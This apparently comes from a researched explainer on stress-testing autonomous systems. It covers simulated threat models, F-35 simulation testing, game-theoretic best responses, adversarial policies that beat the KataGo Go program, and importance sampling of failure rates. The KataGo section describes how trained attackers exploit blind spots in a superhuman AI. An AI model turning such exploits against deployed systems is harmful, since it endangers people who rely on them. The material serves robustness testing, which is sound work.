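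How demanding the tests are depends largely on the width of the ranges. Pincombe illustrates this with temperatures. In the South Australian town of Tanunda, the average minimum and maximum in May are 6.9°C and 17.5°C, and the extremes for the month are −2.1°C and 28.9°C. For Australia as a whole, the extremes are −23°C and 50.7°C. A robot that works throughout the Tanunda range could still fail on a hot summer day inland. A test gives reasonable evidence within the ranges the experts chose, but planners can only hope that the system adapts to conditions outside them.

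Leaving out a critical variable is worse than giving it too narrow a range. Pincombe argues that the biggest problems are likely to come from critical variables that nobody identified, and uses the loss of the British aircraft carrier HMS Glorious as an example. German warships sank her off Norway in June 1940, on her fourth mission to the region. Analysis of radio traffic had indicated that a German force was at sea, but the carrier had no air patrol up and no lookout in the crow's nest. Experts tend to name variables that have been critical before. Pincombe leaves open whether a machine could find new ones, perhaps by shocking the simulated system until something breaks.

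### Many futures without probabilities

In robust decision making, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term policy, planners first find the conditions under which a plan fails and only then consider whether those conditions could occur. This helps them avoid long arguments over how likely a future is before they know whether it would make any difference.

The inputs are a simulation, a list of uncertain factors with a range for each, the design choices under consideration and a definition of failure. The computer picks combinations of values spread across the ranges, without treating any combination as more likely than another, and simulates the system under each one. An algorithm then searches the results for a simple rule that separates the failures from the successes, usually limits on two or three of the factors.

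Suppose a team simulates a delivery drone in 2,000 futures that differ in wind, battery age, route length and when someone starts jamming its navigation. The drone fails in 300 of them. The algorithm finds that 240 of those failures, or 80%, occur when the jamming starts in the first half of the route and the headwind exceeds nine metres a second. Only 280 of the 2,000 futures meet both conditions, and the drone fails in 86% of them, compared with about 3% of the rest.

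The team can now ask experts whether anyone could jam the first half of the route on a windy day. If so, the engineers might add a larger battery or a camera that recognises landmarks, and simulate the futures again. Although 300 of the 2,000 futures ended in failure, the team cannot report a 15% chance of failure, because that share depends on the ranges it chose. If it had included stronger winds, the share would have been higher.

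When the threat is a hazard, the conditions in a rule like this occur by chance, but an adversary could use the rule to plan an attack, for example by checking the weather forecast to decide when to act. The team should therefore ask both how often the conditions would occur by chance and whether an opponent could bring them about or wait for them.

### Eight years to simulate an enemy

The F-35 is a piloted fighter, not an autonomous system, but its test programme provides an unusually detailed public record of what it takes to simulate modern threats. The record comes from the office of the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which reports on major weapons each year.

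The F-35's test plan included missions against modern enemy air defences in the numbers that a major power would deploy. American test ranges, where the F-35 flew against emitters that imitated enemy radars, lacked the newest of these threats. DOT&E therefore required 64 missions in the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), in which pilots sit in simulated cockpits and fly with the F-35's own software. These made up 42% of the mission trials in the plan, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for 2022. Eleven missions defended against aircraft, 22 defended against cruise missiles, and 31 combined attacks on enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

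The largest component was "F-35 In-A-Box", Lockheed Martin's digital model of the aircraft and its mission systems. According to DOT&E, the team was integrating it into a detailed threat environment. That environment needed models of enemy and friendly aircraft, missiles and ground defences, interacting at once. NAVAIR's *Joint Simulation Environment*, a page from the US Navy's aviation command, gives the capacity as thousands of simulated friendly and enemy units.

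The Pentagon moved the project from Lockheed Martin to a government team in 2015 and expected to finish in 2017. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for 2021 reports that the schedule slipped by nearly a year each year for the next six years. The team had underestimated how hard it would be to combine so many models and show that they were accurate enough. In May 2021, an independent review concluded that the project needed more money and people.

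To validate the simulator, the team compared its behaviour with data from F-35 flight tests, both for single components and for the whole system. By October 2022, the accrediting authority considered 74% of the component packages likely to pass, and the team had turned to checking whether the models interacted correctly. The programme's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. According to DOT&E, 65 deficiencies remained in the models of the F-35, the battlespace, and the threats and friendly forces. DOT&E assessed the measures to limit their effects and decided the testing would be adequate. Pilots then flew all 64 missions within the month.

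Flight data can show whether the simulated F-35 behaves like the real one, but testers can't check a simulated enemy missile this way if no American range has the real missile. The simulation of such missiles relies on intelligence, and it was still uncertain after eight years of work.

The work continued after 2023 because each new version of the aircraft's software needs a new model. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, covering the 2025 fiscal year, gives the plan for the next one. The corresponding aircraft software made its first test flight in December 2021, and the team began integrating the model in August 2024. It expected accreditation almost five years after that flight, in early fiscal year 2027, which began this month. At the time of the report, the programme planned to fund only two more models after that, and DOT&E recommended funding one for each release.

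The JSE has also hosted simulated uncrewed aircraft. In a demonstration that the Navy announced in January 2026, F-35 pilots flew with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed aircraft intended to accompany fighters, to develop tactics (Seapower, *F-35 pilots, Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics in Joint Simulation Environment*, 2026). The pilots used touch-screen tablets to control several at once against complex simulated threats (NAVAIR, *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics*). NAVAIR published no measurements of how well the uncrewed aircraft made their own decisions, so the demonstration is not evidence that anyone has verified the aircraft.

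Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes a separate Navy test that exercised more of the autonomy. In December 2025, two small jets, normally used as targets, flew autonomously over a sea range in California. They received commands from a virtual fighter to guard patrol areas, and responded when two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter. Two simulated opponents are a much easier test than the dense defences of the JSE missions, but this test used real jets in real flight conditions.

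### How accurate are the forecasts?

There is little public evidence on how often threat forecasts come true. Armed forces classify their estimates of enemy weapons and seldom publish them beside a record of what the weapons later did. Acting on a forecast can also make it impossible to check. If engineers protect a drone against jamming and the opponent then decides that jamming is pointless, nobody finds out whether the opponent would otherwise have tried it.

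Researchers have scored experts' and intelligence analysts' predictions of political events, but predicting whether a government will fall within a year is different from predicting how a missile crew will react to a drone it has never seen. Pincombe lists famous misjudgements, including Lord Kelvin's claim, around 1895, that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. People remember such claims because they were wrong, so the list shows that experts can fail badly but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

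Testers can use a threat forecast to find faults even when they do not know how accurate it is, since a drone that fails against a plausible jammer has a fault worth fixing. An estimate of the drone's survival rate is much harder to defend if it depends on how often that jammer will appear.

### When the opponent learns

Suppose a military drone survives threat A 99% of the time and threat B only 40% of the time. The testers expect B in 5% of encounters, so they calculate:

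0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9605.

The testers report a survival rate of about 96%. An opponent who learns of the weakness and has enough of threat B will use only that threat, and the rate will fall to 40%. The testers measured correctly, but they wrongly assumed that the opponent's choice of threat would not depend on the system's weaknesses.

The remedy from game theory is to test each design against the strategy that harms it most, called the best response. The engineers then choose the design that performs best in this test. Suppose the drone has a second setting, in which it flies lower and slower and survives A 60% of the time and B 90% of the time. The testers who expected B in 5% of encounters would reject this setting because its overall survival rate would be about 62%. But it is better than the original against an opponent who chooses between A and B, because he cannot reduce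 its survival rate below 60%.

Switching between the settings at random works better still. If the drone uses the original setting with probability p, it survives A with probability 0.60 + 0.39p and B with probability 0.90 − 0.50p. These probabilities are equal when p is about 0.34, and the drone then survives 73% of the time whatever the opponent does.

| Setting | Survives A | Survives B | B in 5% of encounters | Opponent chooses |
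|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 40% | 96% | 40% |
| Low and slow | 60% | 90% | 62% | 60% |
| Random mix, original about a third of the time | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Mixing settings works only if the opponent cannot tell which setting the drone is using before he commits himself. Preparing for the opponent's best response also makes sense only when he is able to choose it. If he never discovers the weakness, or cannot afford threat B, the mixed drone survives 73% of encounters, whereas the original would have survived at least 96%.

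Finding the best response takes more work. With only two threats, it can be read from the table. A real opponent can combine threats, time them and change plans partway through, and the best response may change with every software update. In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is how much more an opponent gains by playing the best response to it than he could gain against perfect play. In the table, if the drone has only these two settings, the original is exploitable by 33 percentage points, the difference between 73% and 40%. Nobody can calculate this figure for anything as complicated as a battle. Testers can train an opponent and measure how much it gains, but the result is only a lower limit, because a better-trained opponent might gain more.

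### Beating a superhuman player

The clearest demonstration of what a trained opponent can find comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself, so it faced a skilled opponent in every game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it.

Their attackers played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. When an attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, so it planned against that particular player rather than a perfect one. The attacker could not see the network's internal values. The researchers started each attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

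The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then added a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games, so they trained a new attacker against the protected version.

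The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. Even with ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. The attacker played poorly in general and lost to human amateurs.

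The method was also simple enough for a person to learn. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90% of the time, without help from a computer. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. It soon learned to beat the original attacker, but attackers with further training beat the new versions. *Beyond the Board* (2024) describes one such attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested later versions and two other defences. For one of the two defences, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds.

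| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | Games won by a ring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same version | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Trained on more positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on more positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
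| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

Each defended version in the table remained open to some form of the same attack. The higher figures for the later versions do not mean that the defence was getting worse, because the attackers and their training differed. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games against every earlier attacker. The attacker that won 42% of games against it had used 26% as much computing as the defence. Another, trained without exposure to the intermediate versions, used less than 5% as much computing as the defence. It won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096.

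Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a system that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions that both sides misjudge. They also found an attack that didn't use a ring. It induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules prevented it from recapturing, and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

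These results do not give a failure rate for drones or taxis. The attackers could play as often as they liked against a fixed copy of their target, whereas someone trying to defeat a drone may get only a few attempts. But a person who captures a working drone, or buys a car that uses the same software as a whole fleet, has something close to that fixed copy. Wang and colleagues also found that the attack carried over to other Go programs. Without any practice against them, the trained attacker won only 6.1% of games against one program and 3.5% against another, while human players used the method successfully against several. Keeping a design secret therefore offers only limited protection if it shares a weakness with a public one.

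### Opponents in defence testing

The Department of Defense guidebook includes adversarial testing among its methods for autonomous systems, and lists exploitable vulnerabilities as a separate challenge. In an adversarial test, a team plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail by any means the rules allow. Simulated opponents can automate some of this work, but a human team can notice that a drone always returns home by the same route and wait for it along the way.

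Cyber testing of the F-35 shows how hard it can be to give such a team what it needs. In 2023, testers examined the aircraft's logistics software, first working with its operators to find weaknesses and then acting as an attacker. Tests on the aircraft itself are more limited. Because these tests could be disruptive, testers have been given only aircraft that will never fly again. In fiscal year 2025, the team carried out only three of nine planned cyber tests, mainly because it had lost staff. DOT&E wants the JSE to reproduce the effects of cyberattacks so that pilots can learn how an attack would affect a mission.

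The speed at which threats change is another problem, most visibly in the recent example of the war in Ukraine. Both sides began with large numbers of small radio-controlled drones, and both deployed jammers to cut the link between drone and operator. Operators changed frequencies, and both sides adjusted their jammers to match. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, and others use image recognition to steer themselves over the last stretch. Soldiers and manufacturers often describe these changes as taking weeks or months, although there are few systematic public measurements of how long each countermeasure worked.

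An automated jammer could pass every test against radio-controlled drones and still have no effect on a drone controlled through a cable. If its testers had taken as long to update their threat models as the F-35 programme took with its simulator, cable-controlled drones would have been in use for years before the first official test against them. Armed forces whose opponents introduce new weapons this quickly probably have to test early against rough models of a new threat, and accept more error in each result than the F-35's testers did.

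## How does a simulation search for failures?

Falsification is the search for a scenario in which the system violates its requirements. A program uses the result of each simulated run to choose the next one, whereas testers who work from a coverage plan choose their scenarios in advance. As a result, most of the program's runs test scenarios in which the system is already close to failing. If the taxi barely avoids a car that cuts in 12 metres ahead, the program might try 11 metres next.

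### The system as a black box

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem in terms that fit cars, aircraft and ships. There is a system under test, a simulated environment, disturbances that the testers may introduce, and a requirement that each run either meets or violates. For the taxi, the disturbances might be errors in its distance measurements and changes in another driver's speed, with new values at every time step. Once the testers have fixed the system and the environment, the disturbances determine what happens in a run, so the simulator acts as a function f that turns a sequence of disturbances x into a history f(x) of positions and speeds.

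Falsification looks for any x whose history violates the requirement. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable violating x under the nominal distribution p(x), which gives the probabilities that testers assign to conditions and to other actors' behaviour in normal operation. Testers may also want the probability that an x drawn from this distribution leads to a violation, which requires different methods to estimate.

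A black-box search uses only the system's inputs and outputs. Formal verification works from a mathematical model of the system's internals and can prove that no failure exists, but it has to account for every possible execution and soon becomes impractical. Although researchers have proved properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this, according to Corso and colleagues. A black-box search cannot prove that no failure exists, but it can test almost any program, including one whose code is secret.

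Corso and colleagues use the term "adversary" for the program that picks the disturbances. The testers run this program themselves, and it can control things that no real opponent could, such as the fog or the random errors in the taxi's sensors.

### Scoring a near miss

The program needs a score that shows how close each run came to a failure. If each run returned only "pass" or "fail", all safe runs would get the same result, and the program could do little better than choose runs at random.

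One way to obtain this score is to write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The requirement "always keep 2 metres away" means that d(t) − 2 must never fall below zero, where d(t) is the distance in metres to the nearest road user at time t. The robustness score is the smallest value of d(t) − 2 during the run. If the distances are 9, 5, 2.6 and 4 metres, the score is 0.6, so the taxi met the requirement by 60 centimetres. If the closest approach were 1.5 metres, the score would be −0.5, and a negative score means the taxi violated the requirement. For "eventually", the score is the largest value instead, because the system only has to succeed once.

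An optimiser then changes the disturbances to lower the score. Suppose a slower car enters the taxi's lane while the taxi is travelling at 50 km/h. The taxi waits half a second, then brakes at 5 metres per second squared until the speeds match. With these invented figures, a short search might go like this:

| Run | Gap at the start | Other car's speed | Smallest distance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
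| 1 | 20 m | 30 km/h | 14.1 m | 12.1 |
| 2 | 12 m | 30 km/h | 6.1 m | 4.1 |
| 3 | 12 m | 25 km/h | 3.7 m | 1.7 |
| 4 | 12 m | 20 km/h | 0.9 m | −1.1 |

The fourth run is a counterexample, and the engineers can replay it to see what went wrong. Practical optimisers search less directly. A genetic algorithm keeps the scenarios with the lowest scores, combines their values and makes small random changes. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a scenario with a higher score, so the search does not get stuck in a region where every small change raises the score. A Stanford AI Lab overview of these methods also lists Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next run.

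When a requirement combines several quantities, the optimiser can get closer to a failure without changing the score. Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision if they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. They are safe if either separation is large enough, so the score at each moment is the larger of the two margins above these limits. Suppose they are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet vertically. The margins are 2,500 and 50 feet, so the score is 2,500. Reducing the vertical separation to 60 feet brings the aircraft closer to a near mid-air collision, but the score stays at 2,500. Corso and colleagues describe several remedies, including rescaling the quantities, smoothing the score, and using a second algorithm to decide which quantity to work on in each round.

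No score helps much if a failure comes without near misses. If the taxi's camera misses pedestrians only when the sun is at a particular height, runs with the sun higher or lower may all look equally safe, and the optimiser will find the failure only by luck.

Disturbances that change over time make the search far larger. With five choices at each of 40 steps, there are 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷, possible sequences. Some programs therefore build the sequence one step at a time, choosing each disturbance based on the situation reached so far. One method uses a rapidly-exploring random tree, a branching record of simulated situations that the program keeps extending towards situations it has not reached before. The Stanford AI Lab describes how researchers used this method to test an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. They found failures in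 which the car ahead moved in complex ways that ordinary sampling would rarely produce.

### Rewarding likely failures

Adaptive stress testing treats the choice of disturbances as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its choices to increase the total. Here each action is a disturbance, and its reward is the logarithm of its probability under the nominal distribution, so rarer disturbances earn lower rewards. A run that ends without a failure also receives a penalty, and testers often make the penalty larger the further the run was from failing.

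Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the run that ends in failure with the highest total reward has the most likely sequence of disturbances.

Suppose gusts push a drone sideways over four time steps. Each gust is independent and follows a standard normal distribution, so a gust of size x has a likelihood proportional to e^(−x²/2). The drone crashes if it meets one gust of 4 and three of 0, and it also crashes if it meets four gusts of 1.5. The relative likelihoods are:

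- one gust of 4: e^(−4²/2) = e^(−8)
- four gusts of 1.5: e^(−(4 × 1.5²)/2) = e^(−4.5)

The second sequence is e^3.5, or about 33, times as likely as the first. Either would count as a success in plain falsification. Adaptive stress testing favours the second, with its four moderate gusts, which would point the engineers to a weakness in steady wind.

The factor of 33 compares two exact sequences, so it doesn't show which kind of failure is more common. Suppose any gust of 4 or more brings the drone down, regardless of the other three. The chance of at least one such gust in four steps is about 13 in 100,000, while the chance that all four gusts are 1.5 or more is about 2 in 100,000. A single strong gust would then be the more common cause of crashes, even though the most likely individual crash sequence contains four moderate gusts. Engineers can use the most likely sequence to choose what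 to examine first, but they need a separate calculation to find how often the drone will crash.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) concentrates on the most likely failures because the surroundings in many applications, such as driving, are too unpredictable for anyone to eliminate failures completely.

### Near collisions between aircraft

Researchers first applied the method to aircraft collision avoidance. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system that instructs pilots when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS had performed very well, but engineers expected it to issue many more unnecessary alerts as air traffic became denser. Lee and colleagues were on the ACAS X validation team and received prototypes from the agency, so they could stress test the system while its developers could still change it.

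The search program looked for the most likely encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision. The simulator included models of the sensors, the aircraft and the pilots, and controlling each of these directly would have been complicated. Instead, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, the program chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generators. A seed fixes the random draws that follow it, so the same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter. The program needed the probability of each step, but not the positions of the aircraft or the software's calculations.

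The program chooses seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, in which each branch represents one choice of seed. It runs an encounter to its end, records the reward for every branch it followed, and starts again. It returns more often to branches that have led to high rewards, but still tries others. There are too many seeds to give each one a branch at the start, so the program adds branches gradually.

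In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues compared tree search with direct Monte Carlo search, which draws encounters at random. They reported that the tree search performed significantly better, both at finding near collisions and at finding likely ones. Random sampling is a weak baseline when failures are rare, but many stronger search methods need information about the simulator's state, which this simulator did not provide.

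The team tested encounters between two aircraft and among three. It also compared ACAS X with TCAS using differential stress testing, a variant that searches for likely encounters in which the new system fails and the old one does not. A regulator deciding whether to replace a working system may find these encounters more useful than a list of the new system's failures, some of which the old system would share. The team reported its results to the ACAS X developers to guide the design and help assess its risks.

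*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. It also introduced deep reinforcement learning as an alternative to tree search, using a neural network to select the disturbances. Once trained, the network can generate disturbances for new starting conditions without a new search.

### Ships and delivery drones

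In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained a network of this kind to cause collisions between ships. It controlled two ships near the one under test and could set up to five new waypoints for each. The reward encouraged the two ships to intercept the ship under test and discouraged abrupt turns.

After ten million training steps, the network caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic cases on which it had trained. This rate does not estimate how often the ship would collide at sea, because two other ships would seldom both steer towards it there. The result was not very surprising, because the researchers already knew that the simplified collision-avoidance system dealt with threats one after another and could not take account of several ships at once.

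They then changed the system so that the ship turned to port instead of starboard to avoid a collision. The same network now caused collisions in only 19 of the 100 cases. After another ten million steps of training, with each run using one of the two versions at random, the network reached 55 collisions. Most of the apparent improvement in safety came from testing the new version with a search program trained on the old one.

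The results of training also varied from run to run. In the first comparison, a network with a memory of earlier observations caused 68 collisions, and one without caused 58. Over five training runs each, the averages were 66.8 and 65.2, a difference too small to show that the memory helped. A single run of each would have been misleading, but repeating the comparison was slow because each training run took about five or six days on 64 processor cores.

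In *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer*, Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a cloud-based air traffic system that coordinates many drones. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on records of earlier stress tests. The transformer chose which drone to disturb and how, for example by placing an obstacle or degrading the network connection, and a separate filter removed physically infeasible disturbances. They report that, in more than 700 hours of simulation covering two regions absent from the training data, this method was over eight times as efficient at finding vulnerabilities as tests guided by experts.

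That comparison favours the new method because engineers had already used the expert-guided tests to find and remove bugs, so those tests had few left to find. The transformer found problems that the existing tests had missed, which is what a developer needs at that stage, but the result doesn't show which method would find more in an untested system. The transformer also used some types of disturbance much more than others, so it may have missed failures that only the less-used types cause.

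### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A program rewarded for every crash tends to learn the easiest way to cause one. In road tests, that may mean swerving a car from the next lane into the taxi when the taxi has no room to move. Such crashes can make up much of what a search finds, as they did in the faster of the two sets of tests by Ghazal and colleagues.

The simplest remedy is to add a penalty to the score when another car breaks the traffic rules, as researchers cited by Corso and colleagues did. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the other driver's aggression adjustable. It sets an angle α between 0° and 90°, multiplies the reward for obstructing the car under test by sin α, and multiplies the reward for driving efficiently by cos α. At 0° only efficiency counts, apart from fixed penalties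 for collisions and bad driving. At 30° obstruction has a weight of 0.5 and efficiency 0.87, and at 90° only obstruction counts. Testers can raise the angle gradually and record where the car under test begins to fail, which is more informative than a collision that the other driver was determined to cause.

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, judge each crash after it has happened. They discard it if the other car cut in or braked at less than a safe distance, or ran into the car under test from behind while accelerating. For two cars in the same lane, with speeds in metres per second, their safe distance in metres is:

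(rear car's speed² − front car's speed²) / 10 + 0.2 × rear car's speed + 5.

The first term is the difference between the two cars' stopping distances if both brake at 5 metres per second squared. The second is how far the rear car travels in a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, and the 5 is a fixed margin in metres. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the safe distance is 10 metres. If the front car is travelling at 20 metres per second instead, the safe distance rises to 32.5 metres.

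Ten metres at 90 km/h is a gap of 0.4 seconds, which most human drivers would consider dangerous. A car with perfect sensors and a 0.2-second reaction time could avoid the crash, so the rule is defensible for an autonomous car. With a one-second reaction time, the safe distance would be 30 metres, and the rule would discard many crashes it now accepts. The number of failures counted as valid therefore depends partly on how well the testers expect the system to drive.

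The researchers used the rule in the search as well as in the final count. They first trained another car to cause crashes in a simple two-dimensional simulator, with a large bonus for valid crashes and a penalty for invalid ones. A genetic algorithm then replayed the successful manoeuvres from different starting positions and speeds. Within the same limit of 4,000 runs, this found 60–70% more valid failures than the trained car alone. They also tested a reinforcement-learning program from earlier research that rewarded all crashes equally. It found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that chose the other car's moves before the run began, so the reward evidently mattered more than the learning program's ability to react to the car under test.

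Humeniuk and colleagues tested two small driving programs, each facing a single other car on a two-lane road. They checked their rules against 50 scenarios that people had labelled by hand, and watched recordings of the failures to confirm that the car under test was at fault. Such rules would be harder to write for a crossing with pedestrians, cyclists and several cars, where more than one road user may contribute to a crash. The rules could also exclude scenarios that matter, such as a drunk driver cutting in at an unsafe distance. Passengers in a self-driving taxi would still want it to reduce the force of that collision.

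### Two hundred copies of one failure

An optimiser that finds a failure will often find it again with slightly different numbers. A taxi that fails with a gap of 12 metres probably also fails with a gap of 11.9 metres, so the second failure adds almost no information. If engineers fix the cause, both failures disappear.

Humeniuk and colleagues dealt with this by grouping failures after the search. They removed near-duplicates and described each remaining failure as a sequence of events, such as "the other car cuts in, brakes, collision". They counted the events they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into another, and used an algorithm to group similar sequences. For each driving program, about 200 failures formed about 12 groups. The most common problems were changing lanes without enough room and failing to brake when the car ahead slowed down.

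For one of the two programs, choosing the starting positions with a genetic algorithm produced 31% more failures than choosing them at random, but only about 10% more groups on average, and the second difference was not statistically significant. The count of 12 groups also depends partly on the researchers' choices, because they tuned the grouping to match about 100 scenarios they had already sorted into seven groups.

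Testers can also look for variety during the search. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use an easy-to-run simulator to choose a limited number of tests on a target system that is harder to test. Their program groups the scenarios it has already tested and gives priority to new ones that lie far from every group or between two of them. Among these, it selects scenarios that are predicted to fail, after correcting for failures that occur only in the simulator. In tasks that included driving and controlling a four-legged robot, they report finding up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods did with the same number of tests on the target system.

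### When the search finds nothing

If a search runs for a week without finding a failure, the taxi may be safe throughout the simulated conditions, or the program may have tried the wrong ones. The maritime study includes examples of both. In one traffic case, the ship under test was much faster than the two around it, and two of the three learning algorithms failed to cause a collision. The third succeeded by sending one of the slower ships on a much wider intercepting course and then turning it sharply. In two other cases, all three algorithms failed, and Sitorus and colleagues explain that neither of the surrounding ships could have reached the one under test. The evidence for this is the ships' speeds and positions, not the failed searches.

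Corso and colleagues write that confidence in a system's safety increases as further sampling finds no failures. This is reasonable as an informal judgement, but testers cannot use an ordinary optimiser's runs to calculate how confident they should be. The runs are not a random sample of what the taxi will meet, so the zero-failure formula for road miles does not apply to them. The Stanford AI Lab leaves open how sure testers can be, and calls for algorithms with formal or probabilistic guarantees.

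A search can guarantee that a range of scenarios contains no violations if the testers know how quickly the score can change. In the cut-in example, with the other car at 30 km/h, each extra metre of gap adds one metre to the robustness score. Suppose the testers try every whole number of metres from 10 to 40, and the lowest score is 2.1. No gap in that range is more than half a metre from one they tried, so no score can be below 1.6. These 31 runs therefore rule out a violation at every gap between 10 and 40 metres.

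The number of runs needed for the guarantee grows quickly with the number of parameters. Testing 31 values of each of four parameters would take 923,521 runs, and a disturbance that changes at every time step adds a parameter for each step. The testers also have to establish the limit on how quickly the score changes, which is difficult when a neural network controls the brakes. Even then, the guarantee covers only the parameters and ranges in the search, so 31 runs with safe gaps in dry weather don't rule out a failure on ice.

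Testers can check whether their search is able to find a serious fault by putting a known one into a copy of the taxi's software and running the same search for the same time. If the search misses it, a week without failures on the real software is not good evidence that the software is safe. Even if the search finds it, other faults may be too rare or too different for the search to find.

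## How is a failure probability estimated from simulated runs?

A search for failures shows how a drone can crash, but its operator also needs to know how often it will. Testers can estimate this from simulation by drawing the disturbances at random from the nominal distribution, or from another distribution if they correct for the difference.

### Counting failures

The simplest method is plain Monte Carlo simulation. Testers run the simulator N times with disturbances from the nominal distribution and count the failures. If K runs fail, they estimate the failure probability as K/N. When the true probability is p, the count has variance Np(1 − p), so the estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

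relative error = √((1 − p)/(pN)), which is almost exactly 1/√(pN) when p is small.

Since pN is the expected number of failures, estimating p with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the drone crashes once in a million runs, the testers need 100 million runs to see that many. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² runs.

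At one second per run, 100 million runs would take a single computer more than three years, or a thousand computers a little over a day. If a detailed simulator needed a minute per run, the thousand computers would take about ten weeks.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing disturbances from a second distribution, called the proposal, under which failures are frequent. The testers then give each failure a weight, which is its probability under the nominal distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. If the proposal makes a certain gust a thousand times more common than it really is, each crash in that gust counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs:

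estimated probability = (1/N) × sum over failed runs of p(x)/q(x),

where p(x) is the nominal probability (or density) of disturbance x and q(x) is its probability under the proposal. On average this gives the right answer, because each disturbance appears q(x)/p(x) times as often as it should and the weight cancels that factor.

Suppose a drone meets one gust per run. Gust sizes follow a standard normal distribution, and the drone crashes if the gust exceeds 4.75. The probability of this is about 1.0 in a million. The testers draw gusts from a normal distribution with the same spread, centred on 4.75 instead of zero, so about half the runs end in a crash. The weight of a crash in a gust of size x is e^(11.28 − 4.75x). Six runs might go like this:

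| Gust drawn | Result | Contribution, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | Safe | 0 |
| 4.1 | Safe | 0 |
| 4.6 | Safe | 0 |
| 4.9 | Crash | 6.18 |
| 5.3 | Crash | 0.92 |
| 5.9 | Crash | 0.05 |

The contributions from the six runs average 1.2 in a million. This is closer to the true probability than six runs would usually get, because the contributions vary so much. Their variance is about 5.4 times the square of the true probability, so the relative error after N runs is √(5.4/N). Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 540 runs, compared with 100 million for plain Monte Carlo.

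The ideal proposal distribution would produce only failures, each in proportion to its nominal probability. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so one run would be enough. But testers cannot build this distribution without already knowing the failure probability, so all practical methods approximate the ideal distribution.

### Failures that the proposal misses

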